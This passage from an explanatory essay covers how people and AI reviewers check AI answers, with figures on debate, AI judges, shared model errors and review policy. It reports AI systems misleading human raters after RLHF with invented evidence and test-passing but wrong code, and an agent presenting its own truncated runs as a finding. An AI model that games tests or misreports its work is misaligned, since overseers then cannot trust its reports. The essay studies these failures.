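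A rough calculation supports this. People who score 57% on questions with four options might know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. The model also scored 57% when the researchers simply asked it each question. Someone who answered the 43% they knew and copied the model on the others would score about 76%, almost exactly what the participants achieved. The same calculation for the story questions gives 72%, but people scored 77%. On those questions, they could check the model's claims by asking it for a quotation and searching the story for it.

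The model also made people much more confident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When Bowman and colleagues combined the participants' votes, 81% of the answers the group was 99% sure of were correct.

### Debate and critique

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose. Suppose one copy argues that a firm has 72 hours to tell its customers about a data breach. The other can quote Article 34 of the GDPR, which sets no such deadline. The judge then only has to decide whether the article gives a 72-hour limit, and doesn't need to know the rest of the law.

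In a critique, a model lists possible faults in an answer and a person decides which are real. This could be especially useful for catching omissions, which non-experts rarely notice. For example, the model could point out that the 72-hour answer doesn't mention the regulator.

Debate made judges more accurate in early tests. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked people who had read a story to argue about it in front of judges who hadn't. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser, known as a consultant. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

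The consultant in the first of these studies is less realistic than it sounds, because the researchers had it argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed it would score 50%, so almost any sensible method would look good by comparison. A real chatbot chooses its own answer, so if it is right 75% of the time, a judge who always believes it will score 75%.

Kenton and colleagues tested this more realistic version in 2024, using weaker models as judges. As Recchia and colleagues recount, debate had no consistent overall advantage over a consultant that chose its own side. Judges did better with debate when the stronger model favoured the wrong answer and worse when it favoured the right one, so debate raised both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result.

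AI critiques of an answer can also be wrong. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find faults in AI-written code. The model caught more bugs than the human contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but it also invented some. Contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. But these contractors could program, and a non-expert would find it harder to tell which bugs were imaginary.

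### What judges believe about the model

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments of their own and told participants that the model was usually but not always correct. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again. The researchers had chosen the questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, got exactly three of each person's four right.

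People scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model. They would have scored 75% by copying the model's original answers.

We can estimate from the published figures how well participants reviewed the model's answers. They ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was initially wrong, a catch rate of about 38%. This slightly overstates their performance, because in 20 of those cases the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. They also failed to accept about 18% of the model's correct answers. Since the model gave three correct answers for every wrong one, participants lost more by rejecting correct answers than they gained by catching wrong ones.

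To beat a model that is right 75% of the time on questions like these, a reviewer needs a catch rate more than three times their false alarm rate. If the model is right 95% of the time, the catch rate must be more than 19 times as high. With that more accurate model, a reviewer who caught 90% of the errors would still do harm if they also rejected 5% of the correct answers. Few non-experts are that accurate, which is also why editing the invented 100-passage document did more harm with the stronger model.

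Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which made them less inclined to follow the model. On average, someone in this group who began undecided would have become 74% sure of the model's original answer, compared with 83% for someone who hadn't read the arguments. Those who read the arguments also did better on the questions the model had got wrong. They scored 73% overall, against 69% for the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

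Because talking to a chatbot has limits, the second experiment gave people time to search the web. Each of 106 hired freelancers answered 48 questions. For every question, they read GPT-4's answer and explanation, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. Half also received a list from GPT-4 of things to look up. Experts had confirmed that whenever GPT-4's answer was wrong, at least one item on the list would probably point a non-expert in the right direction.

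| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers | 75% |
| People with web research | 74% |
| People with web research and GPT-4's list | 73% |

Each freelancer was paid at least $840 for up to 16 hours of research. On average, they were no more accurate than someone who had copied GPT-4's answers. Both groups also became more confident in GPT-4's answers after the research, including the wrong ones.

The researchers suspect confirmation bias, in which people who expect an answer to be right look for pages that agree with it, as the manager did when she searched for "GDPR" and "72 hours". But everyone received the same description of the model, so the experiments can't show how much that expectation contributed. Some of the questions may also have been too hard for a non-expert to settle in 20 minutes. Either way, a firm that asks non-experts to "research it properly" before accepting an AI's answer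 may make them more confident without making their judgments more accurate.

### Training that makes errors more convincing

Developers commonly train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. The chatbot becomes more correct if raters can recognise correct answers, but otherwise it may learn to produce whatever persuades them.

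Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models on questions about long stories and on programming tasks, then had people spend three to ten minutes judging each result. After the training, people were more likely to approve the models' work, but it was no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people caught fell by about 24 percentage points on the story questions and 18 points on the programming tasks.

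The models learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and consistent arguments. They also wrote programs that were harder to read, some of which passed every test the evaluators had written but failed in other cases. The models did this without being asked, because training rewarded approval from people who couldn't see the errors.

This casts doubt on the methods that seemed to work for Bowman and colleagues' participants, such as asking the same question in several ways and looking for contradictions. A model whose training rewards consistent arguments will contradict itself less often, whether or not it is right. Still, the experiment used small models and rushed judges, and an expert given an afternoon might have caught many of the errors.

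Training a model to debate an opponent may help judges be more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that judges became more accurate as the models got better at winning debates. Accuracy did not improve when they trained a model to persuade the judge without an opponent. The judges were language models, so human judges might respond differently.

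On open-ended work, recent models still seem better at making their answers look right than at getting them right. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI-written research proposals with human-written papers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in how likely they were to succeed. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which AI agents tried to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, and Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that the AI "will claim otherwise".

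This doesn't prove that training on approval is the cause, since good presentation may just be easier to learn. But developers now often use AI in place of human raters, and a model can also learn to write answers that AI raters score highly. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", though this is one user's impression and not a measurement.

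### A second AI as the reviewer

Many people already use AI output without waiting for an expert to check it. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a survey of British business leaders by the research company GWI. Some were using one AI to check another, and 56% had made a major decision based on AI output that later proved wrong or misleading.

How well this works depends on what the second AI has to do. It can be excellent at commenting on a piece of work. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, describes a Harvard working paper in which AI models and well-paid experts reviewed unpublished research papers. Former journal editors, who weren't told which reviews were the AI's, preferred them in the large majority of cases. An AI judge did too, but the editors' opinion counts for more because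 they have spent years judging whether reviews are useful.

Deciding which of two pieces of work is better seems to be harder. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2025) had a model and human specialists choose the better answer in each pair. The model agreed with dietitians 68% of the time and with mental health specialists 64% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random guessing.

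*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests newer models on a subject where nobody can look up the answer. The test contains 92 pairs of AI-written proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly in 60% of pairs. Baig, Joren and Benton estimate that a human colleague would have managed 77%.

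The test has so few pairs that someone guessing at random would usually score between 40% and 60%. Even the best model was barely distinguishable from a guesser, and nearly all the others scored within that range, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The scores are therefore little help in ranking the models.

The human score of 77% describes only clear cases. Researchers agreed with each other just 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. Baig and colleagues then had them talk in pairs and revise their scores, which cleared up some simple misreadings, and kept only strong preferences, those with a difference of at least two points on a five-point scale. On an ordinary pair of proposals, one expert's verdict may be a poor guide to the next expert's, and a firm that replaced the expert with an AI would lose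 less than the headline gap between human and AI scores suggests. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong also doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks from its own work, such as designing charts and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff grade the results as they would a colleague's. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in the November round, none of six models met the group's standard for employees on any task.

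*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the sort of error a reviewer would have to notice. GPT-6 Astra was running a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do, which would look like an interesting result in a finished report. An experienced researcher would ask why so many runs were blank, but a second AI that shared the first one's assumptions might just praise the clear write-up.

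A more capable AI model isn't necessarily a fairer reviewer. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce a model's bias towards its own work, and sometimes increased it. A firm that uses AI to review AI should at least use a different model from the one that did the work.

### When two models agree

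Using a different model removes the most obvious bias, but the two may still make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions about regulations, and each gets 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, the second model will also be wrong on about 10 of the 100 questions the first got wrong. If both learned from many of the same misleading web pages, the second might be wrong on 60 of those 100 questions.

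| Out of 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
| They disagree | 180 | 80 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

If two models make independent errors, their agreement cuts the risk of a wrong answer from 10% to about 1%, but if they share errors, the risk only falls to 6.5%. If the firm sends every disagreement to an expert, it catches 90 of the first model's 100 errors when the errors are independent, but only 40 when they are shared.

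The worse pair might also look more reliable to a manager, because its models disagree on only 80 questions instead of 180, and it needs less than half as much expert time. Nobody can tell which pair is worse without knowing some of the right answers. A firm could find out by having an expert mark a sample of the answers on which the models agree, but it was hoping to avoid having an expert check those answers.

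Real models share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the errors of the most accurate models were highly correlated even when they came from different companies. Using one top model to check another may therefore provide a less independent second opinion than it appears to.

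Agreement between two models is stronger evidence that an answer is correct if the second model has different information, such as live traffic figures where the first had only an old wiki page. Even a much weaker model could then catch the first model's mistake.

### Output that a machine can check

Some work doesn't need a judge, because a simple program can establish whether it is right. The clearest example is a formal proof. A mathematician or an AI writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and the Lean program checks that every step follows from the ones before it. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof is or who wrote it, and someone with little mathematical ability could run the checker. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions a new Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

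But that person couldn't tell whether the statement at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis, so an expert still has to read it and the definitions it relies on. This is far less work than following the proof, and the expert only has to do it once, even if the AI rewrites the proof a hundred times.

Other kinds of machine check leave more for people to judge.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What somebody still has to judge |
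|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The conclusion follows from the assumptions | Whether the formal statement means what people think it means |
| Software test | The program gives the expected result in that case | Whether the tests cover the cases that matter |
| Reproducible exploit | The attack works | How much harm it could do in real use |
| Citation lookup | The source exists and contains the quoted words | Whether it supports the claim and applies to the facts |

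A failed exploit is much weaker evidence than a successful one. A script that retrieves private messages from Moltbook's database shows that the database is open, but if it retrieves nothing, another script might still succeed. Even a successful exploit doesn't answer every question. The curl maintainers found that OSS Scanner's reports were mostly true but seldom described real vulnerabilities.

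When its results can be checked well enough, AI can replace a great deal of expert effort. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to reduce ten faults in a model, including deception and flattery. Public benchmarks already measure these faults, so each agent could propose a training method, try it for about half an hour, look at the score and try again. The best of the agents' methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas didn't help.

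These results and those of Baig and colleagues both concern AI safety research and come from the same fellowship programme at Anthropic. The agents did well when a benchmark showed whether an idea had worked, while the models in *TASTE* had to judge in advance which idea was better. The *TASTE* task is closer to a manager's choice of a cloud design before anyone has built it.

A benchmark score can also be misleading, because a model may learn to pass the test while keeping the fault the test is meant to detect. Chen and colleagues therefore tried the best methods on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on larger models, and the improvements held up. Non-experts can take a similar precaution with a coding agent by keeping a few tests back until the end, because an agent that has seen the tests may write code that passes them but does little else.

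Experts can also turn some of their knowledge into checks that other people can use. A security engineer can write a test for whether a stranger can read each table, and the firm can rerun it after every change with almost no effort. A privacy lawyer can have the firm's system start a 72-hour clock for a deadline whenever someone records a breach. But she can't write a test for whether the risk to customers is high, because someone has to assess what was in the files and what a thief could do with them.

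## How organisations decide who must review

If a laptop goes missing, someone has to assess what was in its files, and a firm does better to decide who beforehand. A review requirement is a rule about which AI output needs checking, who checks it and which step has to wait for the check. The check often ends with a sign-off, where a named person approves the output on record and takes responsibility for it.

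Four published rules take different approaches. *Article 26* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) covers organisations that use high-risk AI systems. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) covers banks' statistical models. The auditing standard ISA 620, which the international standards board IAASB (2026) has just amended, covers auditors who rely on experts from other fields. LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy* covers contributors to LLVM, an open-source toolkit for building compilers.

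| Rule | Who has the duty | What it requires of people | Evidence of competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Developers and users of high-risk AI systems | Competence, training, authority and support | The articles name no qualification |
| SR 26-2 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets, though it isn't enforceable | Expertise, independence and the standing to get changes made | The rigour of the review |
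| ISA 620 | Auditors who use another field's expert | A competent and objective expert, and an auditor who understands enough of the field | Licences, professional standards, earlier work |
| LLVM's policy | Everyone who contributes | Enough understanding to vouch for the work | Answers to the maintainers' questions |

Only LLVM's policy was designed for the output of chatbots and coding agents, but a firm can borrow from all four.

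### The qualities a reviewer needs

The AI Act counts a system as high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, or if it is a safety part of certain regulated products. A manager's question to a chatbot about a breach deadline is not a listed use. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but an employer has to decide for itself what counts as competence.

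Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must in turn design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. The strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example from a camera image. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for the police and border control. Separate checks are sensible because a second person who knows the first one's verdict may simply agree.

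The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that, by focusing on developers, the law neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A developer can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many cases a reviewer gets each day. The employer's duty to provide "support" might include giving reviewers enough time, but the article doesn't mention time.

These duties don't apply yet. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Most systems on the market by those start dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Until the duties start, and for ordinary chatbots afterwards, employers have a weaker duty to support their staff's AI literacy.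 AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level.

The American guidance is more specific about what makes a reviewer effective. Banks use statistical models to estimate things such as how many borrowers will default. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on these models, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The new guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get the model changed.

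A reviewer can easily have two of these and lack the third. A junior engineer who looks after a shop's payment servers may know that restarting them is dangerous but have no power to stop a senior colleague from doing it. A consultant from the company that sold the AI tool may know it better than anyone but still be a poor choice to judge it.

Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following the guidance, and a footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". An opinion piece in American Banker argues that this exclusion leaves a gap, since examiners will still ask banks how they challenge such systems. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to request information on the subject.

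### Showing that someone understands

The auditing standard ISA 620 deals with a problem much like the manager's. An auditor who needs to know whether a company has set aside enough money for its staff's pensions needs an actuary to work it out. According to Masomo Msingi's *International Standard on Auditing 620*, the auditor must still understand the field well enough to define the actuary's task and evaluate the result.

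The auditor first evaluates the expert, asking about any interests that might affect an outside expert's objectivity. Relevant evidence includes professional membership, licensing and the auditor's experience of the expert's earlier work, which are close to Goldman's credentials and track records. Then the auditor evaluates the work itself:

- whether the conclusions are reasonable and fit the other evidence
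- whether any important assumptions and methods are reasonable
- whether any important source data are relevant, complete and accurate

An auditor who can't calculate a pension liability can compare the actuary's list of employees with the payroll. If 300 people are missing from the list, the total is wrong even if the calculation is correct.

The amendment adds that auditors must not use the work of an expert who lacks the necessary competence or whose objectivity they can't ensure. It applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. The standard defines an expert as a person or organisation, so a chatbot doesn't qualify, though a human expert might well use one.

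LLVM lets contributors use any AI tool, but they must read and review everything it produces before asking anyone else to, and they are fully accountable for it. They must also understand their work well enough to answer questions about it, and label it if it contains a lot of AI output. LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* explains that the project adopted the rule after low-quality AI contributions increased during 2025.

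An early draft of LLVM's policy limited newcomers to 150 lines of code, not counting tests, according to It's FOSS. The final policy advises them to start with small changes they fully understand. Unlike curl's cap on open proposals, this advice directly concerns what contributors know. However, a contributor can secretly ask a chatbot for the answers. The policy discourages passing maintainers' comments to an AI, but a maintainer may not be able to tell when someone has done so. One of the policy's examples of a good contribution avoids this problem by including a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether certain changes to code preserve its meaning.

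### When a second review pays

LLVM's "golden rule" is that the benefit of a contribution has to exceed the cost of reviewing it. A firm can make a similar comparison for each review. Suppose an employee has asked an AI a question and checked the answer as well as they can, and the firm is deciding whether an expert should check it too. The decision depends on five quantities:

- *q*, the share of AI answers that are wrong
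- *a*, the employee's catch rate
- *e*, the expert's catch rate for errors the employee missed
- *L*, the average loss from an error that nobody catches
- *c*, the cost of one expert review

An answer is wrong with probability *q*, and the employee misses the error with probability 1 − *a*. The expert catches a share *e* of what remains, and each catch saves *L*. Expert review therefore pays when

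$$q(1-a)eL > c$$

A hypothetical firm's staff get 1,000 AI answers a year, of which 5% are wrong. They catch 20% of these 50 errors, and the 40 they miss cost $4,000 each on average. An expert would catch 80% of those 40 and charge $60 per review. Each review would prevent $128 in losses on average, so having the expert review every answer is better than relying on the staff alone.

But individual answers can differ widely from the average. Suppose an undetected error costs $18,000 in 200 of the answers and $500 in the other 800. The 200 account for 90% of the loss. Expert review saves $576 per answer on those and only $16 on the rest, which is well below the cost of the review.

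| | Staff check their own answers | Expert also reviews all 1,000 | Expert also reviews the riskiest 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of expert review | $0 | $60,000 | $12,000 |
| Loss from missed errors | $160,000 | $32,000 | $44,800 |
| Total | $160,000 | $92,000 | $56,800 |

The example assumes that AI answers are wrong equally often in both groups, that each reviewer catches the same share of errors in both, and that correcting an error costs nothing extra. It also leaves out false alarms. If the expert wrongly rejected 5% of the correct answers and each rejection wasted $200 of work, false alarms would add $9,500 to the cost of reviewing everything and $1,900 to the cost of reviewing only the riskiest 200 answers.

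The firm also has to recognise the risky answers in advance. If the 200 it chose accounted for only half the loss, the total would be $108,000, which is more than if it had reviewed everything. Selective review is the better policy only if the chosen answers account for more than 62.5% of the loss.

The expert's catch rate matters just as much:

| Expert's catch rate | Review all 1,000 | Review the riskiest 200 |
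|---|---|---|
| 80% | $92,000 | $56,800 |
| 50% | $140,000 | $100,000 |
| 30% | $172,000 | $128,800 |
| 10% | $204,000 | $157,600 |

If an expert catches fewer than 37.5% of errors, reviewing everything costs more than having no expert at all. Real experts can fall below this rate. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal properly with the errors, which suggests a catch rate of 25% to 35%. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged. Only one doctor sent no faulty replies, according to Medical Economics. This was a small simulation, and doctors might take more care with real patients, though they might also have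 less time.

An expert who asks the same AI for help may do even worse. The employee has already caught the easiest errors to see, so the expert receives the 40 that looked right. If the AI's replies support 36 of these errors and the expert accepts them, the expert catches only 4, or 10%. Even reviewing the riskiest 200 then saves only $2,400 a year.

Employees may also check an answer less carefully if they know an expert will check it next. If they stopped checking altogether, the cost of the targeted policy would rise from $56,800 to $68,000. LLVM helps prevent this by requiring authors to review their own work first.

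### Sorting the questions

Firms seldom know these quantities exactly, but they can sort questions by what affects them. How harmful an error would be, and whether anyone could undo it, determine *L*. Whether the user can check the answer affects *a*, and so does knowledge distance, since people far from their own field are less likely to notice what is missing. Some of the earlier cases might sort like this:

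| Question for the AI | If the answer is wrong | What the user can check | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formula for monthly sales | Someone corrects the total | The result on a case worked out by hand | The user |
| A draft of a marketing page | The page attracts fewer customers until someone edits it | Facts and links | A marketing colleague, for a sample of pages |
| Whether to restart a payment server | Customers can't pay for a while | The traffic, if they know to look | An engineer who runs the server |
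| Access rules for a customer database | Strangers copy data that nobody can get back | Only the attacks they know about | A security engineer, before launch |
| Whether to report a data breach | The firm misses a deadline or fails to warn customers | The text of the law | The privacy lawyer, the same day |

Who needs to review an AI answer can depend on who asked the question. An analyst who writes database queries every day can check a new one, while a marketing manager might need the analyst to check it.

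Non-experts shouldn't have to judge how difficult or risky each question is, because that can itself require expertise. Experts can instead list subjects anyone would recognise, such as personal data, access rights, safety and payments above a certain amount. An employee then only has to notice, for example, that a question involves a customer's data. Such a list will send some trivial questions to the lawyer, but that is worthwhile if it catches the $18,000 errors.

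The firm then names a reviewer for each subject, and a deputy to cover holidays. The "effective challenge" criteria and knowledge of the local facts are a good basis for choosing them. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* recommends senior review for AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, compliance or customers. Sorting changes by harm is sensible, but this recommendation, like the disputed approval rule at Amazon, selects reviewers by rank rather than by knowledge of the system. Some answers, such as the one about the stolen laptop, need review by both a lawyer and a security engineer.

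Reviewers also need more than the AI's final answer. ISA 620's three checks translate well into a short list of what should come with it:

1. the whole conversation, so that the reviewer can see what the user told the AI and what they left out
2. the sources, which the user has opened after the last AI tool edited the text
3. the assumptions about the firm's systems or contracts, with the origin of each
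4. the results of any tests, including failed ones
5. a sentence or two in the user's own words about what they couldn't check

This takes the employee a few minutes and may save the expert much more time. It also helps the reviewer know when to stop. The engineering professor Karen Feigh points out that people usually know when they have finished creating something, but not when they have checked enough (Wilkins, 2026, *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*).

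The firm should also have an expert check a random sample of the answers that didn't qualify for review. In the example, the 800 lower-risk answers still contain 32 errors. If the expert catches 80% of the errors they see, a sample of 50 answers has about a 20% chance of revealing none, so one clean sample proves little. A sample of 100 would cut that chance to about 4%. It would cost $6,000, which is too much to spend every month but perhaps reasonable once a year. It could still miss rare, very expensive errors.

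To measure the reviewers' catch rate, the firm can add a few answers it knows are wrong to the queue and remove them before anyone acts on them, as Biro and colleagues did. If the sample contains an expensive error about supplier contracts, the firm can add that subject to the list. If reviewers never find anything wrong with a subject, the firm should see whether they catch planted errors before it stops the reviews, because the record would look the same if they weren't checking the answers.

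The firm should repeat these measurements, because changes in behaviour may not last. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

### When review becomes a formality

Reviewers can get into the habit of clicking "approve" without checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that research on automation bias distinguishes two kinds of mistake: following wrong advice and overlooking problems that the machine didn't flag. A lawyer makes the first kind by approving the chatbot's 72-hour deadline for customers, and the second by correcting the deadline but not noticing that the answer leaves out the regulator.

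Training doesn't make people immune to automation bias. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 doctors, who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, worked through six invented cases. They could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did. The researchers inserted serious errors into the advice for a randomly chosen half of the doctors, whose diagnostic reasoning scored significantly lower than that of the doctors who received sound advice. There was no untrained group, so the course may have helped. But a law can't prevent automation bias just by asking people to "remain aware" of it.

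Even people who have formed their own opinion can change it after seeing AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, with and without AI advice. In 560 assessments with AI, they switched their answer to match the AI's 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

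Still, 7% is far from blind obedience, and reviewers' working conditions can be improved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. If a reviewer can approve an answer with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, the firm is encouraging approval, so rejecting should be at least as easy as approving.

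Reviewers can also write down their own answer before they see the AI's, which reduces over-reliance according to the research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*. This makes each review take longer, so it suits the 200 risky answers better than the other 800. Explanations from the AI reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone, but otherwise can increase it. A quotation the lawyer can look up in Article 34 is therefore more useful than a page of reasoning about breach law.

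AI can also help direct a reviewer's attention. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained to use AI evaluated six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. About half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other kinds of model. Their reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors', though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Errors are much rarer in most real work, where reviewers might see so many green lights that they stop reading the answers.

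### Does checking cost more than AI saves?

Expert time is expensive, and some evidence suggests that checking AI's work can take as much time as AI saves. Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, compared AI-drafted replies with the real ones, and concluded that doctors may spend more time editing the drafts than they would spend writing their own (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). In *AI productivity growth will not match the computer revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey cites a trial in which AI made experienced programmers about 19% slower on their own projects. That trial used tools from early 2025, and current ones are much better.

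Wilkins's conclusion that AI is "much more trouble than it's worth" is too sweeping. Frey's own conclusion is that AI speeds up work where errors do little harm and the output is easy to test, and that certifying the work becomes the bottleneck where those conditions don't hold. A firm can have both kinds of work, which is a reason to sort the questions rather than give up on AI or on review.

In the invented example, expert review of the riskiest 200 answers costs $12,000 and prevents $115,200 of losses. It would be worthwhile even at $300 per review. With this policy, reviews and remaining errors cost an average of $56.80 per answer, compared with $160 if staff only check their own work. AI is therefore worth using if it saves more than $56.80 per answer compared with a person who never makes mistakes. The true threshold is lower because real people make mistakes. If AI saves only $20 per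 answer, the firm should do the work another way, but cancelling the reviews would increase its losses.

Often one person saves time by using AI and someone else has to check the result. *AI Debt* describes this as a debt that one person runs up and another has to repay. An employee who produces a report in ten minutes and sends it to a lawyer for two hours of corrections looks very productive if the firm measures only the employee's time. Charging the lawyer's hours to the employee's department would make the cost visible. It could also discourage people from asking for a review, so review should stay compulsory for the subjects on the firm's list.

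Fahn and Li suggest doing more of the checking at the start, by writing specifications and tests before the AI produces anything. Where work cannot be specified that precisely, they want firms to recognise and reward people who catch subtle errors. This is hard because a prevented disaster leaves little to measure, and rewarding the number of objections would encourage false alarms. It would be fairer to test reviewers on a mix of planted errors and answers known to be correct.

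### Where the next reviewers come from

A privacy lawyer can review a chatbot's breach assessment because she has written many herself. If trainees no longer write them, the firm may have nobody to replace her. Tate and Yang (2026) warn in *Like drinking from a firehose* that overworked expert reviewers may resign and that their junior replacements may trust AI more and approve its work faster. In the example, if the catch rate fell from 80% to 50% as a result, the targeted policy would cost an extra $43,200 a year. The firm could spend up to that amount each year to prevent the decline without losing money.

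LLVM labels certain simple, non-urgent problems "good first issue" and forbids anyone from using AI to fix them, because they are mainly meant to help new contributors learn the code. A law department could do the same with minor breaches by having trainees write the assessment without AI before a qualified lawyer checks it. The delay does little harm if the trainees start straight away and the lawyer still sees the case the same day.

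Trainees could also practise reviewing by reading some of the 200 risky answers and recording their verdicts before comparing them with the expert's. The firm would learn each trainee's catch rate and false alarm rate, which are better evidence of readiness than years of service. The expert's verdict would still decide what happens to each answer.

It is uncertain whether practice at reviewing work can replace practice at doing it. The marketing specialists at IG recognised good articles although they didn't normally write them, but the senior engineer at Anthropic credited having learned to program "the hard way". A firm that isn't sure can keep some of both kinds of practice. A firm that trains people also risks losing them to competitors, which gives every firm a reason to let others do the training. LLVM can't stop its volunteers from leaving either, but its policy encourages maintainers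 to spend time on newcomers because that is how the project gets new maintainers.
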